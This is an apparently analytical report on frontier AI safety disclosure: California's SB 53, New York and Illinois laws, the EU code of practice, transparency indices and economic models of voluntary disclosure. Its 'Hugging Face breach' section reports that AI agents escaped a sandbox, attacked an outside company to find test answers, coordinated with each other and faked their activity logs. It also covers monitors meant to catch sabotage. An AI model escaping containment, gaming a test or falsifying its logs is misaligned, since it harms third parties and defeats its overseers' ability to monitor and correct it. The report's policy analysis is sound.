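# Required and Optional Disclosure of Safety Metrics by Frontier AI Developers

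## What are disclosure tiers, and what would a headline safety metric measure?

Safety disclosure in frontier AI means that the companies building the most capable AI models report what those models can do, how the companies tested them and what protects the public if something goes wrong. This reporting was largely voluntary in the United States until recently. In 2025, California passed a law that requires developers to disclose part of this information, and the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). One way to design such rules is to divide safety measures into a required tier and an optional tier. Every covered developer must report the required tier, which consists of a few headline indicators, meaning single figures or ratings that readers can compare across companies. Each developer decides whether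 to report the more detailed measures in the optional tier.

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then support many different applications. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, lawmakers usually set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations, which only the largest training runs reach today.

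The two main documents are the system card and the safety framework. A system card covers a particular model. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a policy proposal from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes it as a public summary of the tests, their results and the mitigations, which the developer releases at deployment and updates after any substantial revision. A safety framework applies across a developer's models. It sets out how the company will assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model acting outside its developer's control, and when the company must respond. Outsiders can use the system card, along with other records, to judge whether the company followed its framework.

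### Obligation, audience and company size

People who write about AI policy use the word "tier" for three different divisions, and a single proposal may contain all of them.

Disclosures can be divided into required and optional. The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes this division in its recommendations on automated AI research. It says companies and industry bodies should publicly share information on trends and risks, while Congress should pass laws requiring transparency about risk management and incidents. In a summary of its 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) lists incentives for joining a voluntary scheme, including anonymous reporting and an upfront payment that developers get back in instalments if they take part in good faith. Under a compulsory scheme, the government can punish misreporting and shield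 honest reporters from some legal liability.

Tiers divided by audience determine who can read the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the paper that IAPS summarises, proposes that only government receive details of training runs, such as model architecture and computing power. Safety test results, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also be shared with independent experts and with other developers that contribute such information themselves. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), an academic proposal addressed to a large machine-learning conference, also uses "tier" in this sense, to describe how openly researchers share the evidence behind a safety claim.

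Whether developers must report a metric is separate from who sees it. ARI would require developers to file quarterly figures on how much of their research AI systems carry out. It would keep the filings confidential and require public summaries only in the category of safety, evaluation and oversight, so a mandatory measure might never reach the public. Developers can also publish test scores that no law requires.

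Company-size thresholds determine which developers must report, but not what they must report. ARI's test combines the compute threshold with at least $100 million of spending on training in the past year. In 2025 Anthropic suggested possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. Its 2026 framework raises the revenue cut-off to more than $500 million a year from AI, with research spending above $1 billion as the alternative, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A developer with $300 million in AI revenue and modest research spending could be covered by the 2025 cut-offs but not the 2026 ones.

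### Figures, descriptions and policies

A metric is a number, or a rating on a fixed scale, produced by a stated measurement rule. "Human experts reviewed 40 per cent of the changes to our training code last quarter" is a metric. "Our engineers review important changes" is a narrative description, and "we maintain a code review policy" is only a statement that a policy exists. A company could truthfully publish both of the last two statements whether experts reviewed 40 per cent of the changes or 4 per cent.

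Most disclosure proposals mix these forms. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists questions about the models that companies use for their own research and engineering. Some ask for proportions, some for descriptions of the safeguards in place, and some for policies, such as which uses the company prohibits. The paper prioritizes four questions, and only one of them asks for a figure, the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews.

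Companies' own commitments also specify topics more than numbers. In the parts of its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, capability evaluations in each risk category it tracks, and its reasoning for deployment, but reserves the right to redact or summarise. Anthropic's 2025 proposal centred on requiring each developer to have a safety framework, publish it and certify that it complies. Anthropic argued that rigid standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Ziosi and colleagues identify how much detail a framework must contain as one of the choices California faces in implementing its law.

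A number makes comparison possible, but it deserves little trust if nobody outside the company can check it. ARI therefore separates auditable measures, which an examiner can recompute from records, from developers' own estimates. Its example of an estimate is "researcher-equivalent hours", which expresses AI work in terms of human research time. ARI would let developers report such estimates only as a supplement.

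### What the candidate indicators would show

There is no standard set of headline indicators, but five kinds recur. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of the strengths and weaknesses of several of these kinds. It proposes 14 metrics for tracking the use of AI in AI research.

Dangerous-capability results describe how well a model performs at something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or assisting with a biological weapon. They give an idea of the damage that could follow if the safeguards failed. Because a low score looks reassuring, developers have an incentive to make little effort to draw out a model's full ability. Scores also vary with the test set-up, and a test can become too easy to measure further progress. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's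 cyber evaluations, so those tests could no longer register improvement. They also expect companies to publish strong capability results for marketing and see a risk that weak ones won't be published. With a skill like hacking, it's hard to say which result counts as weak, because a high score may attract customers and alarm a regulator.

A safeguard failure rate is the share of attacks that get past a protective system. In the version that Chan and colleagues propose, a developer instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant backdoors in a sealed-off copy of its research environment, then measures how many attempts its monitoring catches. This tests whether safeguards work under attack, which a list of safeguards can't show. The result depends heavily on the attacker's skill and effort, so a failure rate of 2 per cent against a half-hearted attacker may be more worrying than 20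 per cent against a very good one. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Incident counts record what went wrong in real use. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses as well as actual harms, which would make the count much larger. The reporting threshold can exclude even serious events. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, when OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, so a count using that threshold would have omitted it. A rising count is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that models misbehave more often or that the developer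 is looking harder. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems that evade detection would keep the count below the true number.

The share of AI outputs that humans review indicates how much checking remains as AI systems take over more of the work, but it doesn't show how careful that checking is. ARI would pair it with a test of whether the oversight is meaningful, including whether a supervisor can still assess each action given the volume and speed of AI output. Chan and colleagues suggest also reporting the proportion of AI outputs with defects at each level of review, which is more informative but takes more work. If closely reviewed work turned out to be as faulty as unreviewed work, a high review rate would provide little assurance.

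Compute used by autonomous systems, usually as a share of the total, shows how far a developer has handed its research over to AI. It can be calculated from usage records, so it is well suited to auditing. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the proportion of internal model use that goes to internally deployed models, in units such as processor-hours and averaged over the month before publication. A high share is compatible with good or bad oversight, so the figure is not a safety result in itself. It is also commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company that saw a rival shift compute towards internal use might feel compelled to speed up its own automation.

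Chan and colleagues advise reading their metrics together. If AI systems play a larger role in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work also rise, the combination could justify much more concern than either trend alone. A required tier with only one or two indicators would give readers few such cross-checks.

### Completeness

Completeness is how much of the decision-relevant information it holds a developer reports, including unfavourable results. Public reporting appears to fall well short of this. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 14 major developers an average score of 47 per cent for transparency about risks and 31 per cent for transparency about mitigations, according to Bommasani and colleagues. More recently, *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observed that almost every leading developer publishes detailed results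 on capability benchmarks, but quoted an index report as saying that reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains spotty". These findings describe how much developers disclose on a subject, but don't show whether the missing results were unfavourable.

For example, suppose two developers each have 12 safety results. Each developer must disclose three of them, all favourable. Disclosing the other nine is optional. Seven of those are favourable and two are bad.

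| Results | Each developer holds | Developer A reports | Developer B reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Required, favourable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Optional, favourable | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Optional, unfavourable | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 6 |

A reports 10 of 12 results (83 per cent) and B reports 6 of 12 (50 per cent), but A omits both unfavourable results while B includes them. Someone deciding whether to deploy A's model would see ten favourable results and miss the two that might have changed the decision. B's readers lack six favourable results, which is a real loss, but they know about both problems. Counting results is not enough to measure completeness, since A scores higher just by reporting more of them. Any sensible score has to treat unfavourable results separately, and probably has to weight them too, because one alarming finding about biological weapons can matter more than a dozen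 routine passes.

Outsiders can't normally calculate this percentage, because they see A's ten results but don't know that the total was twelve. The definition also covers only what a developer holds, so a company that never runs tests that might give unwelcome results could score 100 per cent. Charnock and colleagues raise a version of this problem for internal governance, where pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely.

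### Two rival expectations

Developers A and B publish the same three required figures. People who think about disclosure make quite different predictions about what will happen to the other nine.

On one view, requiring developers to report a few core measures encourages them to disclose more voluntarily. Once every developer reports the same measures, readers can compare companies, and the better ones have a reason to show more. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Chris MacKenzie of ARI argues more generally that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safety. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may improve their practices to look "best in class", particularly when competitors visibly do better. If this is right, A's silence will be noticeable next to B's disclosures, and A will come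 under pressure to report its two bad results.

The rival view is that the required core hides what is missing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat any proposed standard as "a ceiling rather than a floor". The NeurIPS proposal identifies gaming as a first-order failure of any tiered framework. Its concern is that researchers will misclassify their claims, for instance to avoid the burden of public release. A developer under a two-tier rule would be similarly tempted to focus on the few figures that everyone compares and leave awkward findings in the optional tier. Most readers would then be satisfied with A's three favourable figures and not ask about the rest.

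## What must frontier developers report now, and what do they leave out?

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report on safety. New York's rules start in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. These rules mostly list subjects that developers must write about. Developers choose the tests, units and thresholds themselves, so they can comply without publishing any figures that readers could compare with another company's.

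### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have heavier duties. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates four kinds of report.

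| Report | Who files it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, but only large ones include risk results | The public | At or before a model's release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
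| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to recognise a catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the dangers of using the model inside the company. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level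 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs only a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses, and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law.

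The numbers in the statute define which companies it covers, how much harm counts as a catastrophe and when documents are due. None of them measures how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. In their analysis of the bill, staff of the California State Assembly's privacy committee called it "a very light-touch approach" and noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

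The framework also determines how much of its testing a large developer must disclose, because the developer only has to summarise risk assessments conducted under its framework. Suppose a large developer has 12 safety results, two of them bad. If its framework commits it to all 12 tests, it must summarise all 12 results, and omitting the bad ones could make the report materially misleading, which the law forbids. If the framework includes only three of the tests, disclosing the other nine results is optional, unless omitting them would make another statement misleading. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

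The internal-use reports have a similar weakness. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the statute sets no minimum content for one. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has an incentive to skip assessments or make them less rigorous when only an assessment triggers the duty to report. SB 53 reduces this risk somewhat by requiring the developer to explain in its framework how it assesses internal use, and to follow that framework.

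SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, and to report critical incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. Developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

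A large developer that breaks the commitments in its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements. The Attorney General can bring a civil action, but the law gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

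This makes the framework more credible, but it also makes precise promises risky for the company. The state can more easily enforce a promise to withhold a model if its safeguards fail more than 5 per cent of the time than a promise of "appropriate mitigations", so I expect lawyers to prefer the vaguer wording.

An early dispute concerned this kind of self-written commitment. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and communicate honestly about it.

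### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. Kodama and Chen identify two main differences. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and it requires more detailed frameworks. The added detail should make it harder to satisfy the law with general assurances, but it doesn't by itself make two companies' frameworks comparable. When she signed the act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

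Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028, but its incident-reporting rule covers the same events as California's and New York's. Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. Shorter deadlines and audits don't extend reporting to events outside that definition.

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. Its safety requirements for general-purpose AI apply to companies that train a model with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and deploy it in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how a developer can meet those requirements. Signatories to its safety and security chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign. Kodama and Chen note that companies that don't sign have to show that they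 comply by other adequate means, and may face more requests for information.

Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, for each covered model, a report describing the risk assessment and mitigations. The code calls for companies to update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers such as loss of control or help with biological weapons.

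The code prescribes methods in more detail than SB 53 does. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and must give their evaluators adequate access, documentation, computing power and time. The code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. It also requires independent external evaluators for each new model, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one.

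These standards cover the quality of testing, but each developer decides where its tiers begin and which tests to use. One company with three cyber tiers might place a model in the second because it solved a set of hacking exercises, while another company uses four tiers and different exercises. Both could comply, but the tiers wouldn't show which model was more dangerous. The AI Office can compare the models more easily than the public can because it receives the underlying reports.

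The rules on incidents are more specific. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use.

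Signatories have been expected to follow the code since August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* says fines under the AI Act as a whole range from €7.5 million or 1.5 per cent of turnover to €35 million or 7 per cent. For providers of general-purpose models, Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

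### Federal law

The United States has no federal equivalent. A September 2026 explainer from CNA described no broad duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws require disclosure in some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. If a model deceives its testers in a laboratory, its developer might not have to disclose that under either requirement.

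Congress has several proposals on AI disclosure and safety. On 24 September 2026, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford put forward a transparency bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. CNA described another bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It also described a proposal to let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions.

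On 18 November, California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation and presented them as a way to close a federal oversight "gap", according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### What developers publish

When developers choose what to report, they leave a lot out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a Stanford-led group of researchers, gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. The indicators range from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition.

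For 2025 the researchers added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A harder test and a different group of companies would both affect the average, so its fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. Comparing companies within that year is more informative, since they were all scored on the same indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score suggests that companies can publish most of the information, though a company training the most dangerous models may have more security reasons to withhold some of it.

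The 2025 index found companies most opaque about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. The lack of information about use and effects matters for safety because pre-release tests can't show how often safeguards fail once millions of people use a model. The index also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and they ranked in the middle. The index suggests that these companies do enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. This is some evidence that comparing companies won't by itself make them compete to be more transparent.

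The index covers transparency in general, while *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) focuses on the kind of document that SB 53 now requires. It scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

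The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A developer that copied the best existing practice among developers on each criterion would reach 52 per cent, 17 points above the top scorer. The remaining 48 points are for practices that no developer had fully adopted, some of which may be hard to transfer to AI. For example, an aircraft manufacturer can estimate failure rates from decades of flights, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

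Nearly all developers omitted three things. They did not set quantitative risk tolerances, such as a maximum acceptable yearly probability that their model would contribute to a mass-casualty attack. They did not specify the capability levels at which they would pause development. They also lacked a systematic way to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds, but not to set a numerical tolerance or commit to pausing. A framework could omit all three and still cover the ten subjects in the statute.

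Both assessments predate SB 53's entry into force, so they provide a baseline but can't show what the law has changed. They also assess only documents, and a company might handle risks better or much worse than its framework suggests.

The signs since then are mixed at best. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 allows a developer to drop such a promise if it publishes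 and explains the change.

### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of the incident rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the open internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems using stolen credentials.

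Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board they used to communicate, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their own activity logs.

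California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the 10 August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Whether the law required a report is less clear than he suggested.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. It requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

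In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether the deception condition was met, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later described faked logs, which make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. Snow gave his answer before METR published its report.

The statute exempts an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and the statute's wording supports them. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks, and there is no public sign that it planned for the agents to deceive it or attack an outside company.

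The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach too remote from an event with mass casualties or enormous property damage. One could reasonably argue otherwise, because the statute lists an autonomous cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and the agents carried one out. But "materially increased" implies a comparison with some earlier level of risk, and SB 53 does not require developers to measure that level in any standard way, which makes the incident rule harder to apply.

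The rule is also circular. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what the episode implies about future danger, until someone investigates. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it before a developer must report.

The public would have learned very little from a mandatory report anyway. OpenAI would have sent the state the four items listed in the statute, which are exempt from California's public records law. The short and plain statement that the statute requires would not have had to cover outsiders' questions, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long detection took and whether earlier incidents had given warning.

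European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models hacked three companies during tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code's category of serious cybersecurity breach fits the event better than anything in SB 53.

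It is less certain whether OpenAI had to notify the EU, because one of the models involved was unreleased and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests that take place before a model goes on the market (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. The case for a duty to report would presumably have been weaker if OpenAI had used only unreleased models, which is odd because the models still in testing are often a company's most capable ones.

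According to a Euronews report cited in Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the AI Office judged the information both companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more detail in October, but had not so far found a breach of the Act. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

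Most of what the public knows therefore came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published its own account and gave METR and Redwood access that California's rules did not require. A firm interested only in minimum compliance would have done considerably less. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it completely secret.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded, so their account covers the company's mistakes in much less detail than the agents' actions.

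The breach shows why optional disclosure can put open companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't cooperate. By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED cautioned that the silence of Google DeepMind, xAI and others didn't mean they had had no failures. Meta later disclosed incidents too. Without a common duty to report, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has secure test environments or undisclosed failures.

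California has since turned to its general legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate controls, misled the public and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Prosecutors can get far more information through a subpoena than from an incident report, but they need to know that something has happened before they can send one.

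In August, OpenAI itself proposed widening California's SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. GovAI goes further and recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

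### The case for starting with flexible rules

The main defence of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows which standards to set. Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues set out this "trust but verify" approach for California in 2025.

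The argument is persuasive. If the legislature had written a particular cyber test into the statute, companies might now be reporting a score that every leading model had maxed out. A fixed metric would also have drawn testing effort before anyone knew whether it predicted real harm. Flexible reporting lets developers try several methods, and regulators can later require the best one.

One argument for a narrow incident rule is that a small office could struggle to find the important cases among hundreds of trivial ones. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Politics also limited what the bill could require. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, that would have required annual third-party audits. Wiener told KQED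 that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. He now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

I find the case for flexible measurement stronger than the case for the narrow incident rule. Uncertainty about which test best predicts danger justifies not prescribing one, but it is a poor reason to leave out an event in which a company's models escaped and attacked a third party, because unexpected events are the most useful evidence for an exploratory law. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, also say California will have to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

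SB 53 currently relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It protects whistleblowers and penalises false statements, but it doesn't require outside auditors. The penalty works only if someone can discover that a statement is false, and vague statements are hard to disprove.

Changing what developers must report will generally take another act of the legislature, although Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the three definitions that determine which companies the law covers: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This yearly review doesn't have to include the definition of a critical safety incident or the contents of the reports. An earlier version of the bill gave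 the Attorney General power to make rules, but legislators removed that power and left the department to advise them instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated summaries of critical safety incidents every year from January 2027. If it keeps to the interpretation Snow gave in August, it will not count the Hugging Face breach as one of these incidents.

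## Does economic theory predict that a required core draws out the rest?

SB 53 lets developers choose whether to publish many of their results. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since around 1980, usually for companies reporting to investors or sellers describing goods to buyers. In these models, the effect of a required core on other disclosure depends on why developers stay silent. If they stay silent because disclosure is costly, requiring a headline indicator can make them publish less. If they can stay silent because nobody knows whether they ran the tests, a duty to run them makes them publish more.

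### Unravelling

Suppose developers have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each can publish its true score or nothing. If nobody publishes, readers assume every developer has the average score of 50. Developers above 50 do better by publishing, so they publish. Readers now know that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, and assume they score 25 on average. Those between 25 and 50 then publish too, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

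*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that unravelling doesn't depend on competition. In its example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box.

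The proof is by contradiction. Vagueness can help a seller only if sellers of different quality make the same statement, so that buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will then pay a price between the values of the best and worst of these products. The seller with the best product could get a higher price by stating its quality exactly, so it does. The same reasoning applies to the next best, and so on until every seller has revealed its quality.

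*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so he does best by reporting everything. Developer A published 10 of its 12 results and left out the two bad ones. In this model, readers would know that two results were missing and assume the worst about them, so A would do better to publish them.

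The prediction that developers will disclose voluntarily depends on several assumptions. Readers must be able to check what developers publish. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Publishing must cost nothing, and readers must agree on which results are good. Readers must also know that the developer has the data. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Finally, readers must infer that a developer withholding results has bad ones.

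Milgrom also considered buyers with limited attention. If a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes that any unreported data are no better than the worst reported. A developer with 12 results, whose readers will look at only three, would therefore publish the best three. A required core of three would stop this cherry-picking, because developers could no longer choose which three readers see. But it could use up the readers' attention, leaving developers little reward for publishing the other nine.

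### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) added a fixed cost of disclosure. Part of that cost is the work of preparing and checking a result, but the larger part may be what competitors learn from it. In AI, attackers may learn from it too.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from a to a + w, and publishing costs c, in the same units. With w = 1 and c = 0.1, publishing costs a tenth of the difference in value between the best and worst possible scores.

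A developer with score x gets x − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, readers give it the average score of the silent developers. Publishing is worth more to developers with higher scores, so there is a cut-off, T, above which they publish. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, writes this condition for any distribution as T − c = the average score below T. When scores are evenly spread, that average is halfway between a and T:

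T − c = (a + T) / 2

T − a = 2c

Dividing by the width of the range gives the share of developers that stay silent:

Silent share = 2c / w

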